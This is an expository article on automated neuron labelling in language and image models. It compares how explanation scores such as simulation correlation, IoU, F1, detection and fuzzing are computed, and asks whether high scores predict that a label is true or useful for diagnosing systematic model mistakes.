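# Whether high neuron explanation scores predict usefulness for diagnosing model mistakes

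## Neuron labels, their scores and the diagnosis of mistakes

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list before it. A *neuron* is one entry in the list computed by a hidden layer, which is a layer between input and output. The number it produces for a given input is its *activation*. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its neurons produces one activation per token. Training adjusts the network to improve its outputs, but nobody chooses what each neuron will react to, so anyone who wants to know what a neuron detects has to find out afterwards.

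In automated neuron labelling, a program collects inputs that strongly activate a neuron, a language model writes a short description of what they share, and another program rates how well the description fits. The descriptions are called *labels*, such as "days of the week" or "legal clauses", and the ratings are called *explanation scores*. People want labels partly for debugging. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) labelled 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, in the hope that the labels would help people uncover spurious correlations and trace known faults to their source.

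A neuron label's score usually measures how well the label fits a set of activations. It does not measure how useful the label is for finding, explaining or repairing a fault in the model. An engineer with a faulty model and many labels will naturally start with the highest-scoring ones, but this makes sense only if the scores also predict that usefulness.

### Neurons, firing and learned features

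Researchers define "neuron" differently. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, use the word for a single dimension of the output of any network component. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, use it only for the intermediate dimensions of the feed-forward layers in a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. Projects that label neurons in language models mostly use this narrower definition.

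Researchers also disagree about when a neuron *fires*. Feldhus and Kopf count any positive activation. For image models, *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) requires an activation above the neuron's own 99th percentile. The choice matters because a label may fit the strongest one per cent of a neuron's activations but fit the rest badly.

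A single label suits a neuron that detects one thing, but many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they fire on diverse and apparently unrelated inputs. Hernandez and colleagues show one that fires on dog faces and on cupcakes. The usual explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over several neurons. Many researchers have therefore turned to *learned features*. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first, re-expresses those activations as a much longer list of numbers, and each entry is a learned feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents a pipeline that labels and scores learned features much as other pipelines do neurons, but findings about neurons do not necessarily hold for learned features, or vice versa.

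### From activations to a scored label

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) established the approach that the field followed, using GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes how the work is divided among three models: a *subject* whose neurons need labels, an *explainer* that writes the labels, and a *simulator* that helps score them.

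Choi and colleagues, who built on that work, ran a corpus of chat logs and web text through the subject and kept the passages that activated each neuron most strongly. For one neuron, these passages were about reinforcement learning, a technique that trains programs by reward. The researchers then put brackets around the strongly activating tokens, showed 10 to 20 of the passages to the explainer, and asked for a description. They repeated the request with varied prompts to get a pool of candidate labels.

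They scored each candidate label on a part of the corpus that the explainer had not seen, using the 20 passages with the highest activations and 5 random ones. The simulator used the label to predict the activation at every token in these passages, and the label's score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning" scored 0.83, compared with 0.74 for a label that a person wrote for the same neuron. For another neuron, the scores of five candidates ranged from 0.01 to 0.86, and the best candidate was a list of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB". The pipeline keeps the highest-scoring label, at a cost of about five cents per neuron.

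Other scoring methods do not use the correlation. Some ask a language model for a yes-or-no judgement on whether a passage fits the label. Hernandez and colleagues compared the labels from their system, MILAN, with human descriptions of the same neurons, but they considered agreement a sanity check and said the real test of a labelling tool is whether it gives people insights they can act on. Nearly all of this scoring concerns inputs. Feldhus and Kopf regard scores that test a label by changing the neuron's activation and observing the effect on the model's output as the most rigorous, and they note that most automated scores are still correlational.

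### A systematic mistake, and four ways a label might help

A *systematic mistake* is an error that recurs on a describable class of inputs. For example, an image classifier might label an apple as an iPod because somebody has written "iPod" on it, and it will make the same kind of error with other objects and other words. Misclassifying one blurred photograph is an ordinary error.

Goh and colleagues demonstrated this fault in 2021 in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, and it persists in vision-language models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, cites a benchmark in which misleading text in the image reduced the accuracy of 99 such models by 26% on average. Many larger systems also use CLIP to process images, and according to *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), this makes the fault a risk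 in applications such as autonomous driving.

To reproduce the fault on a small scale, Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier on ten classes of photograph and printed the correct class name in the corner of half the training images, so that the network could learn the text as a shortcut. The classifier correctly identified 58.8% of test images with randomly chosen class names printed on them, compared with 69.9% of images without the misleading text.

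An engineer who inherits this classifier, with a label for every neuron, might use the labels to *locate* the units involved in its mistakes. She could search them for "text", "word" or "letter", as Hernandez and colleagues did, and get a shortlist, but only if she already suspects the text in the pictures. If all she has is a folder of misclassified pictures, she first needs help *naming the condition* under which the classifier fails. She might check which neurons fire unusually strongly on those pictures and find that their labels repeatedly mention printed words. Experiments on the replica cannot test this second use, because its makers created the condition themselves and so already knew what it was.

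Labels might also help her *predict new failures*, and their wording matters a good deal for this. One neuron in the replica has the MILAN label "words and letters", though Hernandez and colleagues describe it as selective for the words "airline" and "truck". From the label, she could predict that printed words will cause mistakes, but she would have no reason to expect more mistakes from "truck" than from any other word. She would want to know about such differences before choosing test images.

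Finally, labels might *guide a repair* by showing which neurons to switch off and which to leave alone. A label can be good enough for making the shortlist and still be a poor guide to repair. Hernandez and colleagues chose among their text neurons by removing each one in turn and measuring the change in accuracy on ordinary images, rather than by label. They then began the deletions with the neurons whose removal did the least harm.

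Each of the four uses should be judged against what the engineer could have done without labels. *Diagnostic usefulness* is therefore how much better the diagnosis goes with a label than without it. For overlaid text, she has an alternative to labels. *Dyslexify* (2025) traces the fault in CLIP to a set of attention heads, components that move information between parts of the input, and reduces it by ablating them (removing their contribution to the computation). The method relies on causal tests of the heads and doesn't use neuron labels. Even a true label with an excellent score may add nothing if a method that takes less work would have led to the same diagnosis.

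### What must hold for a high score to predict usefulness

Between a high score and a useful label lie five conditions.

1. The label is true of the neuron beyond the sample that produced the score.
2. The score is stable, so that another sample, prompt or scoring model would give much the same number.
3. The neuron affects the model's output on the inputs where the model fails.
4. The label describes that effect, and not only the inputs that set the neuron off.
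5. A person or a program can act on the label.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, read a label as the claim that the neuron fires on all inputs that match it and on no others. A label can therefore be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a unit that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", for which the label "the word stop" is too broad and "stop after don't" is too narrow. A small scoring sample may not reveal either error. This is a bigger problem for diagnosis, because systematic mistakes often occur on inputs unlike those in the scoring corpus. OpenAI's summary of the paper by Bills and colleagues warns that even high-scoring labels could do very poorly on such text. The scorer may also have hardly used the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), which examines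 learned features, argues that a score is evidence about a label only if the scorer beats every rule that ignores the label.

Stability matters because engineers use scores to rank neurons. Feldhus and Kopf note that labels vary with the prompt and the model used to generate them. If the scores vary as much, a neuron's rank depends partly on chance.

A label can accurately describe a neuron that plays no part in the mistake. Huang and colleagues distinguish information that a network *encodes*, which an observer can recover from the activations, from information that it *uses*, which affects the output. Sajjad and colleagues describe the converse problem, that methods for finding the neurons behind a prediction don't show what concepts those neurons represent. Adding labels may not solve this, because a label may describe a different range of a neuron's activations from the one that affects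 the prediction. Choi and colleagues wrote their labels from each neuron's highest activations, but sometimes found that the behaviour they wanted to understand depended on lower ones, which the label might not describe.

Even if the neuron does matter, its label may leave out what it does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It could be raising the probability that the next word starts with a capital letter, or it could be helping to count sentences. The label "full stops" would earn the same score in either case, but an engineer who wants to fix a capitalisation error needs to know which it is.

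Labels can be hard to act on. Atkinson and Feucht remark that many of the best-performing ones are extremely vague. Even labels that look precise can be ambiguous. Huang and colleagues point out that "years between 2000 and 2003" does not specify whether 2000 and 2003 are included, which matters if a program has to turn the phrase into test cases.

Establishing some of these links separately is not enough to infer the rest, because two variables that each correlate with a third may not correlate with each other. Suppose that, across neurons, scores correlate at 0.6 with the truth of labels, and truth correlates at 0.6 with usefulness. The correlation between scores and usefulness can then lie anywhere from −0.28 to 1. (The lower bound is 0.6² − (1 − 0.6²).) Scores could therefore be unrelated to usefulness despite respectable evidence for each link, and only a study that measures both scores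 and usefulness can rule that out.

### Three versions of the question

People can mean three different things when they ask whether scores predict usefulness, and answering one question may not answer the others.

The engineer compares neurons within one model, all labelled by the same method. She sorts the labels by score and wants to know whether those at the top are worth examining. The score depends on the neuron as well as the label, since a neuron that fires on a single word is easy to describe. OpenAI reported that most of its well-explained neurons "are not very interesting" and that GPT-4 failed to understand many interesting ones. If the neurons behind mistakes tend to be complicated, sorting by score will place them lower on the list.

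A second version of the question is whether, on the same neurons, the labelling method with the higher average score also gives more useful labels. For example, on a sample that Choi and colleagues also labelled by hand, the automatic labels averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. If the higher-scoring method's labels were also more useful, that would be a reason to adopt the method, but it would not show which of its labels to trust. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), a study of learned features in robot-control models, treats its labelling method as validated in aggregate but each label as a hypothesis, and one label turned out to contradict its feature's activation.

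The remaining version compares whole sets of learned features. Researchers train several sparse autoencoders, average the explanation scores within each, and check whether higher-scoring sets do better on a practical task. Even the units being scored differ between sets. The result can help someone choose an autoencoder, but it doesn't rank the features within that autoencoder or apply directly to neurons.

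These answers can easily differ. A new labelling method might raise every neuron's score by a tenth and make every label somewhat more useful, even though scores within each method depend only on how simple the neuron is and are unrelated to usefulness. Across the two methods, higher scores would then go with more useful labels. The engineer should switch to the new method, but sorting its labels by score would not help her.

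## How the main explanation scores are computed

The same label for the same neuron can score 0.36 by one formula and 0.87 by another, so an engineer who sorts neurons by score needs to know which formula was used. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) showed in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that the scores in 19 earlier studies share a common form. Each score measures how well two lists match. One list holds the neuron's activation for each input, and the other records how far the label applies to that input. An input can be a whole picture or passage, or a single pixel or token. The entries in the label's list can come from human annotators, a language model's guesses, or the prompts used to generate artificial inputs.

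### Precision, recall and the measures that combine them

Suppose an image model processes 1,000 pictures, and one of its neurons, labeled "dog", fires on 50 of them. Dogs appear in 100 of the pictures, and the neuron fires on 40 of those. It does not fire on the other 60 dog pictures, and it fires on 10 pictures without a dog. Let N be the total number of pictures, F the number on which the neuron fires, L the number that match the label, and B the number that match the label and make the neuron fire.

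Precision = B / L = 40 / 100 = 0.40

Recall = B / F = 40 / 50 = 0.80

Precision and recall here treat the label as a prediction of when the neuron fires, so precision is low when the label is too broad and recall is low when it is too narrow. Anyone who instead treats the neuron's firing as a prediction of dogs will swap the two names and report a precision of 0.80.

Text rarely comes with annotations, as pictures often do, so Huang and colleagues built their own test sentences. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit a label and write a sentence around each, then counted how many sentences made the neuron fire (any activation above zero). To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether that text fit the label.

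It is easy to get a high value for either measure alone. The label "picture" has perfect recall because it is true of every input, and a label that picks out just one of the 50 firing pictures has perfect precision. Researchers therefore often combine the two. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2B / (F + L) = 80 / 150 = 0.53

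Intersection over union, or IoU, divides the number of pictures that match and fire by the number that do at least one of the two:

IoU = B / (F + L − B) = 40 / 110 = 0.36

IoU equals F1 / (2 − F1), so the two measures always rank labels in the same order. For example, an IoU of 0.36 and an F1 of 0.53 describe the same degree of overlap.

One can also write "fires" and "matches the label" as ones and zeros and compute the correlation between them:

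r = (N × B − F × L) / √(F × (N − F) × L × (N − L)) = 35,000 / 65,384 = 0.54

The correlation is zero when the label matches pictures that make the neuron fire as often as chance would predict, but F1 and IoU are still above zero. For example, a label applied to 100 pictures at random would match about 5 of the 50 that make the neuron fire, which gives a correlation of 0 but an F1 of 0.07.

Plain accuracy, the share of pictures on which the label and the neuron agree, works badly for neurons that rarely fire. "Dog" has an accuracy of 0.93, but a label that matches no pictures, such as "unicorn", would get 0.95.

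### Intersection over union in image models

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, applied IoU to pixels. They studied convolutional networks, in which a unit applies the same filter at every position in a picture and so produces a map of activations. For comparison, they assembled pictures labelled for objects, parts, materials, colours and other concepts, with most of the labels marked pixel by pixel. They scored each unit as follows.

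1. Compute the unit's activation map for every picture, and find the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the picture's annotations, and mark the pixels above the threshold.
3. For a given concept, count the pixels that are both marked and part of the concept, and the pixels that are at least one of these. Add up each count over all the pictures, and divide the first total by the second.

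If M(x) is the set of marked pixels in picture x and C(x) is the set of pixels that show the concept, the score is

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ C(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ C(x)|

The procedure repeats this for 1,197 concepts, and the concept with the highest IoU becomes the unit's label. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector if its IoU was above 0.04. A different threshold would have changed the number of detectors, but they report that the ranking of networks stayed much the same when they varied it.

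*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that only a small fraction of units pass the seemingly lax cut-off of 0.04, even in ResNet, the network that Bau and colleagues rated the most interpretable. The 0.5% threshold is partly responsible. If a unit marks 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1, even if every marked pixel falls inside the concept. A low IoU may therefore reflect the size of the concept as well as a poor fit. A unit will also score badly if it detects something missing from the list of concepts, however consistently it does so.

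### Simulation scoring

In simulation scoring, the label's list holds the simulator's predictions, and Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 as the simulator. According to *neuron-explainer*, the scoring code that OpenAI released, the simulator assigns probabilities to values on a scale from 0 to 10, and the code takes the average weighted by those probabilities. For example, a 10% chance of 0, a 70% chance of 1 and a 20% chance of 2 give a simulated activation of 1.1. If aᵢ is the real activation at token i, sᵢ the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, the simulation score is the correlation

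r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

The score ranges from −1 to 1. It does not depend on the scale of the simulator's guesses, so doubling them all would not change it. It depends heavily on the strongest activations, because they are furthest from the average. The code computes one correlation over the tokens from all the excerpts, rather than averaging a separate correlation for each excerpt. A simulator can therefore get part of the score just by identifying which excerpts are relevant, even if it is wrong about which of their tokens activate the neuron.

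The score also depends on which excerpts are used. As Atkinson and Feucht explain, most neurons fire so rarely that a random sample of text may contain hardly any activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported *top-and-random* scores, which mix excerpts containing the neuron's highest activations with randomly chosen ones (five of each, according to Huang and colleagues). *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes this mixture as a way to make the score less noisy that takes little computation but adds some bias. For the dog neuron, suppose that the five pictures with the highest activations all show dogs. About 70% of the time, the label and the neuron will agree on all five random pictures too, and "dog" will get a yes/no correlation of 1 instead of 0.54.

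Even with this help, most labels scored badly. Bills and colleagues labelled all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and the average score was 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses their data. Atkinson and Feucht report that a score of about 0.72 is higher than the scores of roughly 98.5% of the neurons. OpenAI counted "over 1,000" neurons at 0.8 or above, and Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700, so between 0.3% and 0.6% of neurons scored that high.

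Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply when the researchers used the method on larger subject models. Labels written by people scored higher than GPT-4's, but still low. OpenAI takes a score of 0.8 to mean only that, according to GPT-4, the label accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior".

Bills and colleagues worried that a label might help GPT-4 predict activations in a way that made no sense to human readers. When they checked, people did prefer the higher-scoring labels. This gives some reassurance that high-scoring labels are readable, but it doesn't show that they help people diagnose faults.

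Simulation scoring later spread to image models. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) uses SigLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, as the simulator. In its tests, labels from several earlier methods, including Network Dissection and MILAN, predicted activations poorly. Those methods had selected or checked their labels in other ways, so a label could score well on its original test and poorly on this one.

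### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is expensive because a language model has to process long prompts and produce a value for every token. EleutherAI found that simulating five passages took about 24,000 prompt tokens, while its two cheaper methods, detection and fuzzing, each took fewer than 800. At July 2024 prices, scoring a million units with GPT-4o mini would have cost about $4,700 by simulation and $125 by one of the cheaper methods.

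Both methods treat the label as a yes/no classifier. EleutherAI's researchers developed them for learned features, which fire so rarely that most of the variation in their activations comes from whether they fire at all. The methods can also score a neuron's label, once someone has decided what counts as firing. But ignoring activation strength is harder to justify for a neuron that is active to some degree on much of its input.

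In *detection*, the scorer is a language model that reads the label and several passages, then picks out the passages on which the unit should fire. EleutherAI took five passages from each tenth of the unit's activation range and added 20 random passages on which the unit did not fire. The scorer received them in mixed groups of five and did not have to identify the token responsible.

*Fuzzing* tests the label token by token. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens match the label. EleutherAI used 70 passages on which the unit fired. It marked the activating tokens in 50 of them and randomly chosen other tokens in the remaining 20. If a label reads "idioms" and a passage contains "he was over the moon to find", detection only requires the scorer to notice the idiom, while in fuzzing it should accept marks around "over the moon" and reject marks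 around "to find".

The score for either method is usually the *balanced accuracy*, the average of the success rates on the two kinds of passage:

Balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of positive passages that the scorer accepts + share of negative passages that it rejects)

If a scorer applied "dog" correctly to the 1,000 pictures, it would accept 40 of the 50 firing pictures and reject 890 of the 950 others, so the label's detection score would be ½ × (0.80 + 0.94) = 0.87. Guessing gives a detection score of 0.5 on average, but a simulation score (a correlation) of 0. A detection score of 0.6 is therefore only a little better than chance and is not equivalent to a simulation score of 0.6.

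A label that names the right tokens but leaves out the context they need can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, especially if the tokens are common. Detection can also give a high score to a label that describes the right kind of passage but is wrong about the tokens. EleutherAI therefore recommends using both methods. The average of the two scores correlated at 0.61 with simulation scores. But for labels written from randomly sampled passages, detection and fuzzing scores did not correlate at all. The researchers read through individual cases and found that the fuzzing scorer failed to recognise the wrongly marked passages.

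The procedure called "fuzzing" varies between implementations. Neuronpedia, a website where people browse units and their labels, lists a version that uses 100 passages on which the unit fires and 100 on which it does not, with random tokens marked in the second group. EleutherAI's 2024 version put the wrong marks in passages on which the unit did fire, so a scorer could not use the topic of the passage to detect them. With Neuronpedia's settings, a scorer can reject many of the negative passages because they are about something else. The same label could plausibly get a higher score there without identifying tokens any more precisely.

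### Why the same label looks good or poor

The dog neuron could have been labeled "spaniel" or "animal" instead. Suppose 20 of the pictures show spaniels, and the neuron fires on all of them. Suppose also that 400 show animals, including all 50 pictures on which the neuron fires. The three candidate labels then score as follows.

| Measure | "spaniel" | "dog" | "animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
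| Recall | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Intersection over union | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Yes/no correlation | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

"Animal" scores highest on recall, "dog" on balanced accuracy and "spaniel" on every other measure. The measures disagree because they weight the two kinds of error differently. "Dog" wrongly includes 60 pictures and misses 10. The 60 have no effect on recall. They do lower balanced accuracy, but they are divided by the 950 pictures on which the neuron does not fire, so each wrongly included picture lowers the score one nineteenth as much as a missed one. Precision is low because the same 60 pictures are more than half of the 100 dogs.

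None of the three labels is exactly right. Oikarinen and colleagues give a small example where one label, "pet", is exactly right for a neuron that fires on dogs and cats but no other animal. "Pet" and "animal" both have perfect recall, and "pet", "dog" and "cat" all have perfect precision, but only "pet" has a perfect IoU.

Which error matters more depends on how the engineer will use the label, so a single ranking by score cannot serve every use equally well. If she wants to find every neuron that might be involved in mistakes about dogs, a broad label does little harm, since she can examine the shortlist more closely afterwards. If she wants to predict which new pictures will activate this neuron, "dog" will give her the wrong prediction for 60% of the dog pictures, despite its balanced accuracy of 0.87.

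### Scores in use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the correlation between predicted and real activations, although GPT-2 XL and the original Network Dissection models are now mainly of historical interest. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) apply it to neurons in three newer language models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. They group the passages that activate a neuron by meaning, with an average of two to six groups per neuron, and write a label for each group. A language model then repeatedly rewrites each label to improve its score, which raised scores by about 0.05 to 0.10.

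The average scores in the layers they tested ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. These scores are not comparable to the 0.15 that Bills and colleagues reported in 2023, because each newer label only has to fit one group of a neuron's activating passages, whereas Bills and colleagues used one label for the whole neuron.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) still describes writing a label and testing its predictions as the standard procedure for learned features. It also points out a weakness of yes/no scoring that would affect any unit that seldom fires. If a unit fires on only 0.01% of tokens, a random test sample may contain no firing tokens, and then it cannot test whether the label correctly predicts when the unit fires. EleutherAI's method avoids this by including passages on which the unit fires. Detection and fuzzing remain in use, and Neuronpedia's list of scoring methods in 2026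 includes the version of fuzzing described above.

Another group of methods generates the test inputs from the label. A language model writes text or an image generator makes pictures that fit the label, and the score is the average activation on these inputs minus the average on unrelated ones. Atkinson and Feucht describe one such method, which divides this difference by the standard deviation of the unit's activation. This method doesn't need a corpus with many natural examples, but it can miss inputs that activate the unit without fitting the label, because the generator works only from the label.

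Some explanation scores still rely on human ratings. People usually see the pictures that activate a neuron most strongly and judge whether the label fits them, which measures only recall. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead use human ratings to estimate the correlation between a neuron's activations and the presence of the concept, so weaker activations also count, as do pictures that fit the label but don't activate the neuron. Their earlier paper found that several popular measures, including top-and-random correlation, fail basic sanity checks.

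### What the formulas leave out

None of these formulas includes the model's output, the correct answer, or whether the model made a mistake. Suppose the image model misclassified 30 of the 1,000 pictures. "Dog" would get the same scores whether all 30 or none of them were among the 50 on which the neuron fires. The scores would also stay the same if somebody cut every connection from the neuron to later layers, so that it could no longer affect the model's answer. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* makes this objection to Network Dissection, whose scores do not show whether removing a unit would change how the network handles the concept. Even a score based on intervening on the unit has no term for whether the output is correct.

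## Whether a high score means the label is true

A simulation score of 0.8 or more put a label in roughly the top 0.6% of those that Bills and colleagues wrote for GPT-2 XL. Huang and colleagues drew 300 neurons at random from this group and tested their labels on new sentences. On average, the neurons fired on only 64% of the inputs that matched their labels, and only half of the inputs that made them fire matched the labels. An engineer who trusts a label because of its score therefore needs to know how such high-scoring labels could be wrong so often.

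### Testing the best labels on new sentences

Huang and colleagues measured precision with sentences that GPT-3.5 wrote to fit each label, and recall with corpus text on which the neuron fired.

For the label "words expressing appreciation, importance, or overlooking", for example, GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing words such as "grateful", "crucial" and "neglect". If the neuron did not activate on the listed word, the prediction based on the label was false. When a word or phrase had several tokens, the researchers used the highest activation among them.

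In the recall test for the label "color-related words", GPT-3.5 picked out the colours from a list of tokens that included "green", "phoenix", "silver" and "grandchildren". The tokens it rejected counted as firings that the label failed to predict.

The researchers checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid. Most mistakes involved labels about spelling, because a language model has no direct access to the letters inside a token. For those labels, the researchers replaced GPT-3.5's judgement with a simple pattern-matching program. They also threw out sentences where the label was too vague to give a clear answer.

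The labels had an average precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 score of 0.56. Randomly assigned labels had an F1 score of 0.00. The real labels therefore contained a good deal of information about their neurons, but were too inaccurate to predict reliably what a neuron would do on a new input.

One neuron, labeled "days of the week", shows how such errors could mislead someone. It fired on "Wednesday" in "every Wednesday evening", but did not fire on days that didn't follow "on" or something similar. It also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they came after "on". An engineer investigating mistakes about dates would shortlist this neuron, but the label would give her no reason to consider it for mistakes about websites.

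Another neuron had the label "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one adjective, such as "a negligible impact" and "a drastic impact", and the neuron responded about equally to both. It seems to detect the size of a change, whether large or small. They read 100 labels with errors of omission, and at least six involved opposites like this. In most of the others, the neuron fired on a second, coherent group of inputs unrelated to the label, as expected of a polysemantic neuron. Labels about the form of a word had higher precision (0.78) than the rest (0.62).

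Huang and colleagues set a strict threshold by counting any activation above zero as firing, so a weak response that the label did not predict lowered recall as much as a strong one. OpenAI's claim about a score of 0.8 covered only the neuron's strongest activations, which a label can describe well even if its recall is 0.50. But an engineer cannot assume that only the strongest activations matter, since Choi and colleagues sometimes traced a model's behaviour to weaker ones. The low precision is harder to attribute to the strict threshold, because a neuron that does not fire on "Thursday" does not fit the label "days of the week" at any threshold.

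The researchers also trained a simple linear classifier to predict each label's matches from the activations of 16 neurons with similar labels, and F1 rose to 0.73. However, a classifier trained on 16 neurons chosen at random from the layer reached 0.69. Information about the concept was spread widely through the layer, and with this many neurons, choosing them by label helped very little.

### What the correlation of −0.1 can show

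Among the 300 neurons, F1 and the original simulation score had a correlation of −0.1. Every label in the sample had scored at least 0.8, so the study could not compare high scores with low ones, and the correlation does not prove that the score is worthless.

Restricting the range of one variable usually weakens its correlation with another. If r is the correlation across all neurons and u is the spread of scores in the sample divided by their spread across all neurons, then the correlation within the sample is

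r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

provided that the relationship is a straight line with even scatter. Simulation scores across GPT-2 XL have a standard deviation of about 0.2, judging from the 400 neurons sampled in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*. Suppose that it is 0.05 among scores above 0.8. A correlation of 0.5 across all neurons would then shrink to 0.14 in the sample.

The observed figure is even lower. With 300 neurons, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.21 to 0.01, so the restricted range alone would not reduce a strong straight-line relationship to this result. The engineer therefore has no reason to prefer a label scoring 0.95 to one scoring 0.82. But the relationship may well be steeper at lower scores, where many labels are wrong, so a label scoring 0.9 could still be much more likely to be true than one scoring 0.2.

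### How a false label gets a high score

Huang and colleagues explain the poor match between the two measures with an example. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". A test with equal numbers of both years would give the label a precision of 0.5. Of the ten excerpts behind the original score, the five with the highest activations all contain "2000", so the error can only come to light if "2001" turns up in one of the five random ones. If a share p of the corpus contains it, the chance of that is

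1 − (1 − p)⁵, or about 5p when p is small.

If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", a sample has a 0.5% chance of including such an excerpt. In the other 99.5% of samples, a simulator that follows the false label exactly will make no mistakes.

The dog neuron from the previous section shows that the concept doesn't have to be so rare. Its label is wrong about 70 of the 1,000 pictures, because 60 dog pictures don't activate the neuron and 10 other pictures do. The label so has a 93% chance of being right about any random picture, and the chance that it is right about all five is 0.93⁵, which gives the 70% chance of a perfect score mentioned earlier.

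A single contradiction does not lower the score much either. Suppose one of the five random pictures shows a dog on which the neuron is silent, and the other four show no dog and leave it silent too. The yes/no correlation over the ten pictures is then 0.82. Adding up the possibilities, "dog" scores at least 0.8 in about 95% of samples, although its correlation over all 1,000 pictures is 0.54. (Real simulation scores use the strength of activation at every token, so these percentages illustrate the problem rather than estimate its size.)

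More random pictures help, but how much depends on how common the concept is. The table below keeps the label's precision at 0.40 and recall at 0.80 and makes dogs rarer by adding pictures that neither show a dog nor activate the neuron. Each entry is the chance that the random part of the sample contains no contradiction.

| Random pictures | Dogs in 1 of 10 pictures | 1 of 100 | 1 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
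| 5 | 70% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 25 | 16% | 84% | 98% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 50% | 93% |

The label is equally inaccurate in all three columns, yet it is more likely to get a perfect score when dogs are rare. A neuron for a rare word can therefore rank above a neuron for a common one without having a more accurate label. A small sample usually reveals a label that is far too broad for a common concept. "Animal" is wrong about 350 of the original 1,000 pictures, so it would be right about all five pictures in a random sample only 12% of the time.

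### Which measures notice the error

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures for this weakness. Each measure compares a list of activations with a list of label matches, so they could introduce errors into the matches, leave the activations unchanged, and check whether the score fell.

The *missing labels test* deleted about half of the matches at random, to imitate a label that is too narrow. The *extra labels test* added random inputs until there were about twice as many matches, to imitate a label that is too broad. A measure passed if its scores fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons in every version of both tests.

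The researchers ran the tests on real units in eight settings, including output and hidden neurons in image classifiers and the output neurons for 500 common tokens in two GPT-2 models. An output neuron's correct label is known because the neuron stands for one class or token. For hidden neurons, they had to treat the label with the highest IoU as correct. They also simulated neurons that matched their labels perfectly, with firing rates ranging from half of the inputs to one in 10,000.

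Five of the 18 measures passed: correlation over all inputs, F1, IoU, cosine similarity (correlation without first subtracting the averages) and the area under the precision-recall curve (which summarises precision and recall over all cut-offs). Eleven failed, and the results for the other two were inconclusive. The table gives the percentage of real units whose score fell.

| Measure | Half the matches deleted | Matches doubled | Result |
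|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation over all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Recall alone | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fail |
| Precision alone | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | Fail |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fail |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fail |
| Top-and-random correlation | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fail |

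AUC is the chance that the label applies more strongly to a randomly chosen input that makes the neuron fire than to a randomly chosen input that doesn't. Mean activation difference is the neuron's average activation on inputs that match the label minus its average on the rest.

Most of the failures came from rare concepts. For a simulated neuron that fired on one input in 1,000, adding enough false matches to double the total lowered the ordinary correlation by about 0.15, but the top-and-random correlation by only 0.0002. The top-and-random version used 25 inputs with very high activations and 25 random ones, and the random ones hardly ever included a false match. It therefore behaved much like recall, which ignores false matches. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains how the labels in Huang and colleagues' study could have high simulation scores but modest F1 scores.

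The failure of balanced accuracy affects detection and fuzzing scores, which are usually balanced accuracies. Suppose a label is too broad and falsely matches one passage in 1,000. A detection test with 20 random passages has only a 2% chance of including such a passage.

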